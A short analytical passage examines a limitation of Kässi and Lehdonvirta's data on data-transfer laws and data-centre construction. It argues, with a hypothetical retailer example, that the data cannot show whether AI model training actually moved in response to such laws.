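Kässi and Lehdonvirta's data runs to 2024 but does not distinguish data centers full of AI processors from those that store email. They note that advanced AI needs special chips, which are concentrated in a few countries and subject to export controls. A strict transfer law could therefore move ordinary computing into the country that passed it while companies kept training their largest models abroad. The data also does not show whether global cloud companies or local firms built the new sites, which matters for training because few local firms can afford tens of thousands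 of AI processors.

Suppose a retailer responds to a new law in its country by renting a new data centre there for its customer records, but keeps training its language model in Virginia on text the law does not cover. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's method would count the new data centre as an effect of the law, although the training had not moved.
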